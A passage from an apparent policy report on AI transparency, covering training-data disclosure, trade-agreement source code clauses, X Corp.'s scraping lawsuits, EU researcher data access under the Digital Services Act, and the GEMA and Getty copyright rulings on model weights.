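Neither law would tell the illustrator whether a developer used her drawings. A California bill, AB 412, tried to fill that gap for copyright owners. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. That version let an owner sue a developer who did not provide the required list of materials or notice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) set damages at $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Courts are deciding separately, in copyright suits, whether training on such works is lawful.

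Opponents object that developers cannot compile such lists, and much of this objection is sound. Developers can list the addresses of the pages they copy, because crawlers record them, but an address does not identify who owns the pictures on the page. The same drawing may appear on hundreds of sites, uncredited or credited to the wrong person, and there is no complete register of copyright owners.

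Litigation shows that companies can list their training data, but the lists may be unreliable. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used in training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no more. An incomplete list may be worse than none, because an owner whose work is missing will assume that the developer did not use it.

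The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2025 that AB 412 could crush startups and entrench the biggest companies. Damages per violation weigh more on small developers. If 10,000 owners each had a valid claim for $1,000, damages would total $10 million, which could bankrupt a startup but not OpenAI. Large companies can also afford licences. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel told California legislators not to require disclosure to copyright holders and cited the company's deals with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Those deals do not benefit illustrators without one.

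The objection about size supports lower damages and exemptions for small firms more than it supports secrecy. A startup that trains on a few public datasets may also find it easier to describe its data than a company that has crawled the web for years. The large companies that already fill out the European form could do more than they do now.

A search service would avoid the need for a complete list. The owner would submit a drawing, and the developer would compare the drawing's digital fingerprint with those of its training images. OpenAI says in its European summary that it may use a similar technique, hash-matching, to find and exclude illegal material. Such a search would miss heavily altered copies, and developers that have deleted their raw data could not run it. But it would answer the illustrator's question without showing competitors which sources the developer chose, unless they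 submitted enough works of their own to map the dataset. Limiting searches per person would make such mapping harder.

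## Trade agreements that forbid demands for source code

xAI relied on the US Constitution to fight a disclosure law that California had already passed. Software companies can also rely on trade agreements, in which governments promise each other in advance not to make certain demands. Many of these agreements now contain a source code clause, under which a government may not make foreign companies hand over their source code as the price of selling software in its territory.

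### From source code to algorithms

The best-known early ban on demands for source code is Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve Pacific countries signed in 2016. Under the article, a member may not require "transfer of, or access to, source code" belonging to a company from another member "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015). The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. After the United States withdrew, the other eleven countries kept most of the agreement's text in a successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

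The United States, Mexico and Canada agreed to a stricter version in the USMCA, which took effect in 2020. Article 19.16, as published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, is not limited to mass-market software. It also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Under the pact, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. If only the code were protected, a government could still demand an exact account of the steps it carries out, and a program's value often lies in those steps.

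The wording fits machine learning badly. If the programmers at Calder, the invented scoring company, type their model's 21 weights into the program, the weights are part of the source code and the clause protects them. If the program reads the weights from a separate file, as programs for large models do, the weights are neither source code nor a sequence of steps. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), maintained by the trade compliance association ICPA, notes that the pact does not expressly address weights or training data.

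The clause also has no effect on a state's own software, so a ruling like the one on BOSCO would not breach it. The USMCA's digital chapter does not apply to government purchasing, so a school district could refuse to buy a scoring program unless the vendor let teachers' experts examine the code.

### Three laws put to the test

Suppose Calder is a US company that licenses its program to lenders in Canada, which belongs to both pacts, and Canada's parliament is considering three laws.

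A Canadian law that let companies sell scoring software only after placing its source code in a public register would breach the USMCA, because publication would become a condition of sale. The agreement's article on source code has an exception for disclosure to regulators and courts, but it requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure and does not mention the public. Canada could invoke the agreement's general exceptions, which cover, for example, measures necessary to protect public morals, but governments rarely succeed with such defences. *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025), by the US consumer group Public Citizen, counts two successes in 48 attempts under similar World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

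If Calder were Japanese, the CPTPP would apply instead, and the register might be allowed because a program licensed to a few dozen lenders is probably not mass-market software. A register covering popular chatbots would violate both pacts. Canada could still impose it on Canadian companies, but few parliaments would want to expose only their own industry's code.

The second law would have a regulator inspect the code of each scoring program before its release. The USMCA lets a regulator obtain code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Public Citizen takes this to mean that an investigation must already have begun, so regulators can act only after somebody has documented harm. A broader reading is at least as plausible. Bank examiners and food inspectors routinely check businesses that nobody suspects of wrongdoing, and "inspection"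 and "examination" should cover something that "investigation" does not. "Specific" may only mean that the regulator has to name the product.

On that reading, the law is allowed if the regulator opens a separate examination of each program. A rule that every company must routinely file its code looks much more like the condition of sale that the article bans. ICPA has found no completed ruling by a dispute panel under the digital chapter, so a government drafting such a law has to guess how a panel would rule.

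Public Citizen prefers the CPTPP to the USMCA because it does not make access to source code depend on an investigation, and it lets governments order changes that software needs to comply with the law. But the CPTPP is harsher in that it has no exception for regulators like the one in the USMCA, so requiring a code inspection before the release of a mass-market chatbot would probably breach it.

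Source code clauses do not stop a government from demanding test results or running the software itself. Canada's regulator could test Calder's program on a thousand invented applicants before release without seeing the code. Public Citizen compares the clauses to letting drug companies sell medicines without approval, which overstates the problem because drug regulators rely heavily on trial results. Tests can miss deliberate deception, though. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution only then, and Public Citizen argues that scrutiny of the code could have prevented this.

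The third law would make Calder open its code to a university research group. This would violate the USMCA, whose exception covers only regulators and judicial authorities. Parliament might fix this by letting the regulator appoint the researchers as its own experts, bound to secrecy, but the regulator would then choose who examined the code and what they looked for. Public Citizen adds that outside audits may matter most where regulators have little capacity.

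A law that gave researchers free test queries or samples of past scores would not violate the ban on source code demands, because it would not require any code. Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in much this way, by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. Court orders in individual lawsuits are also unlikely to violate the ban, because a judge who tells a vendor to show its code to a defendant's expert is not setting a condition for selling software.

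### The exporters' case

Software exporters fear forced technology transfer, in which a government demands a company's source code before letting it sell in the country, and the code then reaches a local competitor. The company cannot undo the leak, and a lawsuit in that country may be hopeless. Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026) quotes a telecoms industry association that asked US negotiators to resist demands from "China and others" for code. BSA, a software industry group, opposes making code a condition of market access but accepts that regulators may sometimes need it.

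Concern about code theft is a good reason to ban demands that have no regulatory purpose, but a weaker reason to restrict safety inspections in Canada, which exporters seldom accuse of stealing code. Irion (2022) argues in *Algorithms Off-limits* that the clauses add a layer of protection to source code, which copyright and trade secret law already protect, and that accountability will suffer.

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed that new WTO rules on electronic commerce ban source code reviews. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023) reports that the Biden administration withdrew the proposal in October 2023 to give Congress room to regulate large technology firms. The Office of the US Trade Representative said that many countries were re-examining their approach to source code and needed "enough policy space" for the debate.

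Murphy (2023), then at the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted "swift and painful" effects on American companies and workers. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that Congress had approved the earlier objectives by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

The negotiators finished without the clause on source code. The agreement in WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024) has 38 articles, on subjects such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection. The United States did not back even this version. CCIA (2024), a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the negotiators had removed "essential provisions". National Board of Trade Sweden also regretted the omission in *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*.

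In March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted interim arrangements for bringing the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026). The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists China among the members. China, the exporters' main example of a government that demands source code, has therefore accepted digital trade rules that don't limit such demands. WITA's *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal* notes that members must review the agreement within two years of its taking effect and could return to the subject then.

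### The clause returns in bilateral deals

Since 2025 the United States has put the clause into bilateral agreements instead. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) quotes it from all ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" that the second Trump administration has concluded, which are with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

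India has also accepted source code clauses in trade agreements with the United Kingdom and the European Union. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, compares the two.

| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Access for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | No exception for investigations |
| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | For a specific investigation, inspection or similar process |
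| Ten US agreements, 2025–26 | Technology, production processes, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" | As in the USMCA, but only for source code and algorithms expressed in it |
| India–UK, 2025 | Source code and algorithms in it, but not descriptions of them elsewhere | For investigations and similar processes, with express mention of "algorithmic accountability" |
| India–EU, 2026 | Source code | For investigations and similar processes, and to remedy breaches of competition law |

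The ten US agreements may affect AI more than the USMCA does. Their phrase "other proprietary knowledge" could easily include weights, but the exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Under a literal reading, Indonesia could demand a chatbot's code during an investigation but could not make access to its weights a condition of doing business.

The promises are also one-sided. Indonesia agrees not to demand code from American companies, but the United States makes no matching promise. The quoted clauses expressly exempt government purchasing in only five of the ten agreements. Under the others, a public body that wants to inspect a vendor's code before buying may be accused of setting a "condition for doing business".

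Kushe thinks that India gave up more to the EU than to the UK. She argues that the EU agreement lets India "look under the hood" only "after the smoke is visible", while the EU's AI Act gives European authorities ways to examine AI systems at home. But if the clause binds both sides equally, the AI Act suggests how much the exceptions allow, and India could pass a similar law and rely on the same exceptions. The uncertainty is still worse for India, because it would be testing that argument against a much larger trading partner.

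Countries can refuse the clause. *Digital Trade Rulez*, in the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, notes that the UK–New Zealand agreement omits the clause for reasons involving the Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people.

### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The USMCA required its members to decide by July 2026 whether to extend it. Before the review, CCIA told US negotiators that forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" threatened the cross-border supply of AI services. Adding that list to Article 19.16 would protect the parts of a model that the present text probably misses. It would also make laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, harder to defend in all three countries if such a summary counted as disclosure of the data.

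In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, urged the US trade representative to drop the secrecy provisions from any revised pact, calling them far broader than companies need to prevent theft. They also asked whether officials had discussed the subject with technology executives or lobbyists.

Neither side has got what it wanted, and the digital chapter has not changed. Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that the United States declined on 1 July to extend the pact, which stays in force until 2036 with a review every year. By 18 October ICPA had found no formal proposal from any of the three governments on AI source code, weights or training data. Comments for the 2027 review are due in January.

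### Can a treaty bind later legislatures?

A legislature can normally repeal an earlier legislature's laws, but it cannot rewrite a treaty alone, because the other countries must agree. Negotiators settled the USMCA's source code clause in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. The large majorities that CSIS cites were voting on the whole pact, including its rules on cars and dairy products, under a procedure that allowed no amendments. Members of Congress could therefore support the pact without having a view on who should inspect an algorithm.

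Within the United States, a later act of Congress prevails over the pact, so the pact is binding in the sense that Canada or Mexico could bring a dispute over a breach and eventually retaliate with tariffs. Smaller countries can face much harsher consequences. Under Bangladesh's agreement, if consultations fail to satisfy the United States, it may reimpose its 2025 "reciprocal" tariff rate on all imports from Bangladesh. A member of Bangladesh's parliament who wanted to give researchers access to American scoring software would have to weigh the benefits against the risk to the country's exports.

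A treaty can also influence a law before anyone votes on it. Irion obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents show that a digital trade agreement led the Commission to narrow the access to code that the EU's planned AI rules would give public authorities and external auditors. The Commission made this choice before the European Parliament could debate or vote on the rules.

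Defenders reply that every treaty limits later legislatures, that each country gains the same protection for its own companies abroad, and that the exceptions leave regulators enough room. The argument from mutual benefit does not hold for the ten one-sided US agreements. The argument from exceptions is fairly strong for oversight, because regulators can probably examine individual products, governments can usually set conditions when they buy software, and the agreements don't stop anyone from testing systems from outside. However, EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, doubts that similar exceptions in the EU's new digital trade agreements will work in practice.

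The reply is much weaker for public scrutiny. No exception in the USMCA lets a parliament publish a foreign company's code or give it directly to independent researchers. A parliament might reasonably decide against a public register, since publication would give every competitor the code. But trade negotiators have already made that decision, which limits how citizens can check the systems that judge them.

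Better drafting could remove part of the conflict. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) proposes revising the clauses to protect companies' legitimate interest in confidentiality while allowing audits and conformity checks. Kushe wants India to use the EU agreement's five-year review to seek explicit rights to assess high-risk systems before deployment and audit them periodically. The same wording could also give access to outside researchers bound by confidentiality. Exporters would still be protected from governments passing their code to local rivals, and each parliament could decide who inspects the software that affects its citizens.

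## X Corp. against researchers who collect its posts

Trade agreements leave outsiders free to study a system by recording what it does in public. On social media this often means scraping (collecting posts automatically), which many platforms forbid in their terms of use. In July 2023 X Corp., the Elon Musk company that runs the platform formerly called Twitter, sought to enforce its ban by suing a non-profit that had published unflattering research and, separately, a company that sells scraped data. Two federal judges in California ruled against X in 2024, for different reasons, but neither gave researchers a general right to collect posts. The European Union gives researchers that right, with conditions.

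### What the Center for Countering Digital Hate did

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) publishes free reports on hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc* (2024), Charles Breyer, a federal trial judge in northern California, described the three publications that X complained about. A report from March 2021 traced almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. An article from November 2022 disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. A report from February 2023, "Toxic Twitter", examined ten banned accounts that Musk had restored and estimated that those accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising.

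CCDH collected the posts from those ten accounts with SNScrape, a tool that uses the platform's search function. For the two earlier publications it used Brandwatch, a company that licenses X's posts and sells customers software to analyse them. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X says the group borrowed the login of one, a Dutch non-profit called the European Climate Foundation.

X claimed that CCDH had broken the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019, which prohibited scraping without consent. X also claimed that using the borrowed login violated a federal computer fraud law and led Brandwatch to break its contract with X. X put its losses at "at least tens of millions of dollars", because at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work and at least five more had put planned campaigns on hold.

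X accused CCDH of picking its data selectively to scare advertisers away. That accusation deserves an answer, and the $19 million figure is only an estimate, but X knows what it earned from the ten accounts and could have published the true number. X sued over how CCDH got the data rather than for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false and that CCDH knew this or did not care whether they were true.

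### Why the judge dismissed the case

Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024. He dismissed the contract claims under a California statute against "SLAPPs", lawsuits that use the cost of litigation to silence people on public issues. The statute lets a judge throw out a weak claim early if it arises from the defendant's speech. Breyer held that gathering information for a report is part of that speech.

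X's contract claim then failed because of the damages it sought. X attributed its losses to advertisers' reaction to the report, and its lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had alleged no loss that X would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts and published nothing.

California law also limits contract damages to losses the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. When the parties made this contract in 2019, the pandemic had not begun, Musk did not own the platform, and the accounts in the 2023 report were not yet back on it. X argued that its terms warn users that policies may change. Breyer answered that this reasoning would make any change foreseeable and the limit meaningless.

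The First Amendment was a separate obstacle, because a plaintiff cannot avoid the strict rules of defamation by calling the claim something else. Breyer compared X's case with two earlier ones. The grocery chain Food Lion sued a television network over an undercover report on its food handling, and could not recover the sales it lost because of the broadcast. Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, sued activists who had secretly recorded its staff, and could recover what it spent on security because it would probably have spent that money even if the activists had never released the recordings. X asked only for lost advertising revenue, so its claim was like Food Lion's.

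The ruling protects CCDH's criticism much better than it protects scraping. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken its contract, or whether a platform may enforce a scraping ban against researchers. Guy Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* that a platform could probably solve the foreseeability problem by warning users about such losses in new terms. He adds that few scrapers can use the First Amendment defence, because platforms rarely sue them for what they say.

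Courthouse News reports that X's lawyer described the case as one about users' privacy, and that Breyer refused to let X refile it. X appealed. Musk had also threatened another watchdog, Media Matters, with a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued the group in November 2023. A small organisation that reads about these cases may decide not to collect any posts, even if its lawyers expect it would win in court.

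### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026, more than three years after X first sued. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision.

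The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight Institute want the judges to go further than Breyer did. They argue in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) that California courts may refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. They say that scraping made possible research on online discrimination, misinformation about elections and vaccines, and social media advertising. They conclude that a ban that blocks such work should be void when a platform uses it against journalists and researchers.

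This would help researchers far more than a ruling about damages, because it would make the scraping lawful under the contract. Judges would also have to decide who counts as a researcher, and X calls CCDH an activist group "masquerading" as a research agency. It would be easier for them to judge how the posts were collected and used. Someone who collects a modest number of public posts and protects the writers' personal details does little harm, whatever their politics. The borrowed Brandwatch login is harder to defend on this basis, because Brandwatch was a paid service and not a public page.

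### Why copyright law overrode X's terms

Bright Data, the company in the other case, sells datasets it has scraped, scraping tools, and access to networks of intermediary computers that disguise where requests come from. It says its customers include academic institutions as well as large companies. X claimed that Bright Data had broken X's terms and helped customers break them. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same court as Breyer, dismissed the claims in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*.

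When a photographer posts a picture on X, the terms say that she still owns it. She grants X a non-exclusive licence to display and distribute it, so she can still let anyone else use it. Under copyright law, the holder of a non-exclusive licence cannot stop other people from copying the work. Yet X's terms also forbid users to copy anything on the platform except by the means X provides. X was using a contract to take a right that the photographer had kept, the right to stop others from copying her picture.

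X could have asked its users for ownership of their posts or an exclusive licence to them. Alsup pointed out that this would endanger the protection US law gives platforms against many claims over material that other people provide. X wanted to leave ownership and its burdens to the users and still charge others for copying.

Contracts are enforceable under state law, and federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state rights that are "equivalent" to copyright, but courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right. Alsup relied on the broader principle that a state-law claim fails if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. He found that X's terms obstructed the Copyright Act in three ways.

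- They interfered with the photographer's own rights. She may want a school to have her picture, but the terms would stop the school from scraping it.
- They removed fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission, for example for criticism or research. X's ban applied whether or not a use was fair.
- They fenced off material that copyright leaves free to everyone, such as user names and numbers of likes. Alsup cited *Feist*, the phone book case, for this point.

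A state-law claim can survive such a conflict if it serves a substantial interest outside copyright, and Alsup named privacy as an example. But X sells access to the same posts through an interface, and he concluded that it was happy for others to copy them "so long as it gets paid". He also distinguished X's terms, which apply to hundreds of millions of people who never negotiated them, from a contract negotiated between two companies.

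### "Information monopolies"

Alsup began his order with the phrase "information monopolies", which comes from *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ won a temporary order keeping the profiles accessible while the two sides litigated. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022. The judges worried that platforms would create information monopolies if they could decide, on any basis, who may collect public data that the platforms use but do not own. LinkedIn's members had written their own employment histories, but LinkedIn could have become the only company able to analyse them in bulk.

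The phrase expresses a concern about the public interest and does not settle whether a scraping ban is enforceable. hiQ later lost the case because LinkedIn enforced its user agreement. Rub cites this loss as a reason other judges may not follow Alsup, who acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not decided the question before him. Critics could also object that Alsup came close to treating fair use as a right, when it has traditionally been a defence against infringement claims.

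Rub still prefers Alsup's approach to the alternatives. In January 2024 Meta lost a similar suit against Bright Data because its terms did not cover scraping while logged out. A company can fix that by rewriting its terms, but rewriting a term won't make it enforceable if federal law overrides it.

### Server costs, privacy and payment

X later filed a stronger complaint. Alsup's second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), issued that November, describes the harm X alleges from scraping. According to X, scrapers account for 3% to 5% of its total traffic, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests for some kinds of page. They also request old or obscure posts that ordinary users rarely open, which X has to fetch from slower and more expensive storage. X says this leads to server failures and delays, and that it spends over $100 million a year on extra capacity.

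In May, Alsup had thought that a scraper might burden a server less than a browser, since it may need only one of the dozens of files that make up a page. After seeing X's new figures, he found serious harm at least plausible. He let X pursue claims about how Bright Data gained access to its systems, including that it used fake accounts and rotated through millions of internet addresses to get around X's limits. He again rejected the claims about copying and selling the posts.

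X has yet to prove these allegations, which concern industrial scraping. Collecting the posts of ten accounts, as CCDH did, would put very little load on X's servers. Since July 2023, X has shown most of its content only to people who log in, and it limits how much each user can see. A university team that wanted millions of posts would have to stay within those limits, pay for the official interface or risk a claim like the one against Bright Data. Alsup stressed that the law generally allows X to use such barriers. So although X doesn't own the posts, it can keep much of the control over them that he refused to let it have by contract.

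X's privacy argument has some merit too. When a user deletes a post, X can delete its own copy but not the copies that scrapers have sold. X also says that it checks who buys its data, while Bright Data will sell to almost anyone. Alsup did not deny these dangers but replied that X was not asking for anything that would address them. X also sells the posts itself, which makes it a less convincing guardian of its users' privacy. But researchers can pose the same danger, because they may keep posts about health or politics long after the writers have deleted them.

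The dispute over payment has sharpened because posts are useful for training AI. The Hindu reports that Musk accused Microsoft and OpenAI of scraping X's data for that purpose. X can fairly say that it pays to store the posts and that rich companies should not get them for nothing. But users license their posts to X royalty-free, so they could make the same complaint about X. Alsup left X a way to recover some of the money by arguing that Bright Data's customers would have had to pay for the official interface if they had not found a way around its limits.

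The argument for payment is much weaker against people who study the platform. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, observe that platforms have been closing off their data to stop competing AI companies from training on it without permission. Researchers also lose access as a result. A platform could avoid this by charging AI companies and giving researchers separate, cheap access, which is roughly what EU law now requires.

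### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. Article 40 gives outsiders two ways to study those risks.

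| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the platform | Any data the research needs, including internal data |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at research organisations, once a regulator has vetted them |
| Who handles the request | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
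| Main conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security | The same, plus a commitment to publish the results free of charge |

CCDH's kind of research fits Article 40(12) better, since it relied on public posts. Researchers would need Article 40(4) to find out how often X's software recommended those posts, or how many complaints X had received about them.

When a regulator sends a platform a vetted request for data, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it believes that it does not have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator decides whether to amend the request. For example, if researchers asked a platform for the internal rules its moderators use to remove posts,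 it might offer a summary or let the team read the rules in a secure room. The Act's preamble says that a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

As in the Dun & Bradstreet case, a public authority, not the company, decides what a claim to secrecy justifies. Here, though, the researchers may then see the material themselves, in confidence, and must publish their findings.

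### The decision against X

The European Commission ruled in December 2025 that X had broken the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that, on Article 40(12), the Commission found X had set restrictive eligibility rules, taken too long to review applications, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent access, including scraping. Under the decision, platforms also may not set prices that restrict research, turn researchers away because of where they work or live, or ban scraping by contract. The Commission rejected X's narrower reading of "systemic risk", which would have excluded more projects.

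The €120 million fine covered three breaches. The other two concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for improving access.

The Commission has therefore answered the question Breyer left open, whether scraping bans are enforceable, at least for researchers who meet the Act's conditions and study risks in the EU. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the decision and called it a "secret censorship ruling", but the duty to share data does not itself require X to remove any post. Critics may fear that research will be used to demand removals, and CCDH does call for platforms to exclude certain users. But anyone can dispute those demands in public, and X is better placed than most to do so because it has all the data.

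### Forty-nine applications

The vetted route opened on 28 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counts 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms. Some applications concerned AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained any data at that point. Regulators had refused at least one application.

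The refused request came from two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi's article for the DSA Observatory, explains what went wrong. The team wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for internal data such as reported content and the guidelines for enforcing community standards.

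They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the route opened. But TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decided the application under Irish administrative law. It refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, finding that the application failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, because it had sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. The team had also given too little information about its commercial independence, its data security, why it needed that data for those periods, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

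The application never got far enough for TikTok to have to invoke a trade secret. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept most of the blame and advise others to prepare a request like a legal filing, with help from their university's lawyers and security staff. Their advice is sensible, and strict checks are reasonable for data that may reveal people's political views, but such demands favour large universities. Two professors with full-time posts failed to prove that they were researchers, so a small non-profit would probably find the process harder still. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, which leaves much of the work to one regulator.

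Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot for the scheme, report that some platforms proposed a simpler arrangement in which the platforms would test researchers' hypotheses themselves. Meta's collaboration with about two dozen academics on the 2020 US election shows the risk of such an arrangement. A later independent study found that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it had not disclosed temporary changes to Meta's algorithms during the election. The academics did not know about the changes, so they could not have corrected for them.

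Even if a team's application for vetted access succeeds, its findings will be hard to check, because its contract with the platform will stop it from sharing the data. Other researchers cannot repeat the analysis, and peer reviewers may not be able to see the data behind it. Many of the posts used in a scraping study remain public, which is a good reason to protect scraping as well as vetted access.

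## GEMA and Getty Images: do authors have a claim on the trained model?

X's users keep the copyright in what they post, and so do most of the writers, songwriters and photographers whose work AI developers have gathered from the web. Their lawsuits usually concern the copies a developer makes while collecting training data, or the outputs a model later produces. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich had to consider whether a model's weights can themselves count as a copy of works used in training. If the weights are a copy of a song, the songwriter has a claim on the model even if nobody ever prompts it for the song.

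The claimants were Getty Images, which licenses photographs, and GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. Getty lost on 4 November, and GEMA won a week later.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

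The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT's matching output to be a coincidence. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that they found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and held that this is itself a reproduction under copyright law. Germany lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis), but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the judges refused to apply that exception because it covers copying to extract information from a work, and OpenAI's models had kept the work itself.

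The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI must also give GEMA information and pay damages, in an amount still to be set, but finds some of the court's reasoning unconvincing. GEMA lost a smaller claim, that ChatGPT had wronged the songwriters by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

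The order is difficult to obey because developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges knew this but still made developers responsible for preventing further infringements. Output filters would keep the lyrics from users but leave them in the weights. Retraining without the lyrics would remove them but would be very expensive. A developer could also buy a licence, or keep the model on servers outside Germany, though it would still be responsible for what German users receive.

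OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, and the case is pending before Munich's higher regional court. It could still reach the CJEU. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case pending there about Google's chatbot Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the CJEU has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. Such opinions do not bind the judges, and liability for a model's answers would not by itself mean that its weights are a copy.

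In 2026 the Munich court went further in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the picture or the song. They found that Suno infringed copyright by training on the six compositions in the case, storing them in the model and offering the model to the public, and also through the model's outputs. They applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it was not fair use.

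### Getty's photographs in London

Getty sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in 2023. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claims about training and outputs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty's database right claim depended on these, so it fell too.

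Getty's remaining claim relied on a rule meant for traders in pirated goods. UK law forbids importing, possessing or dealing in an article that the trader has reason to believe is an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) sets out Getty's theory that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright, so bringing them into the country was like importing pirated goods. This theory applied whether or not any photograph remained inside the weights.

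In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court disagreed. She held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

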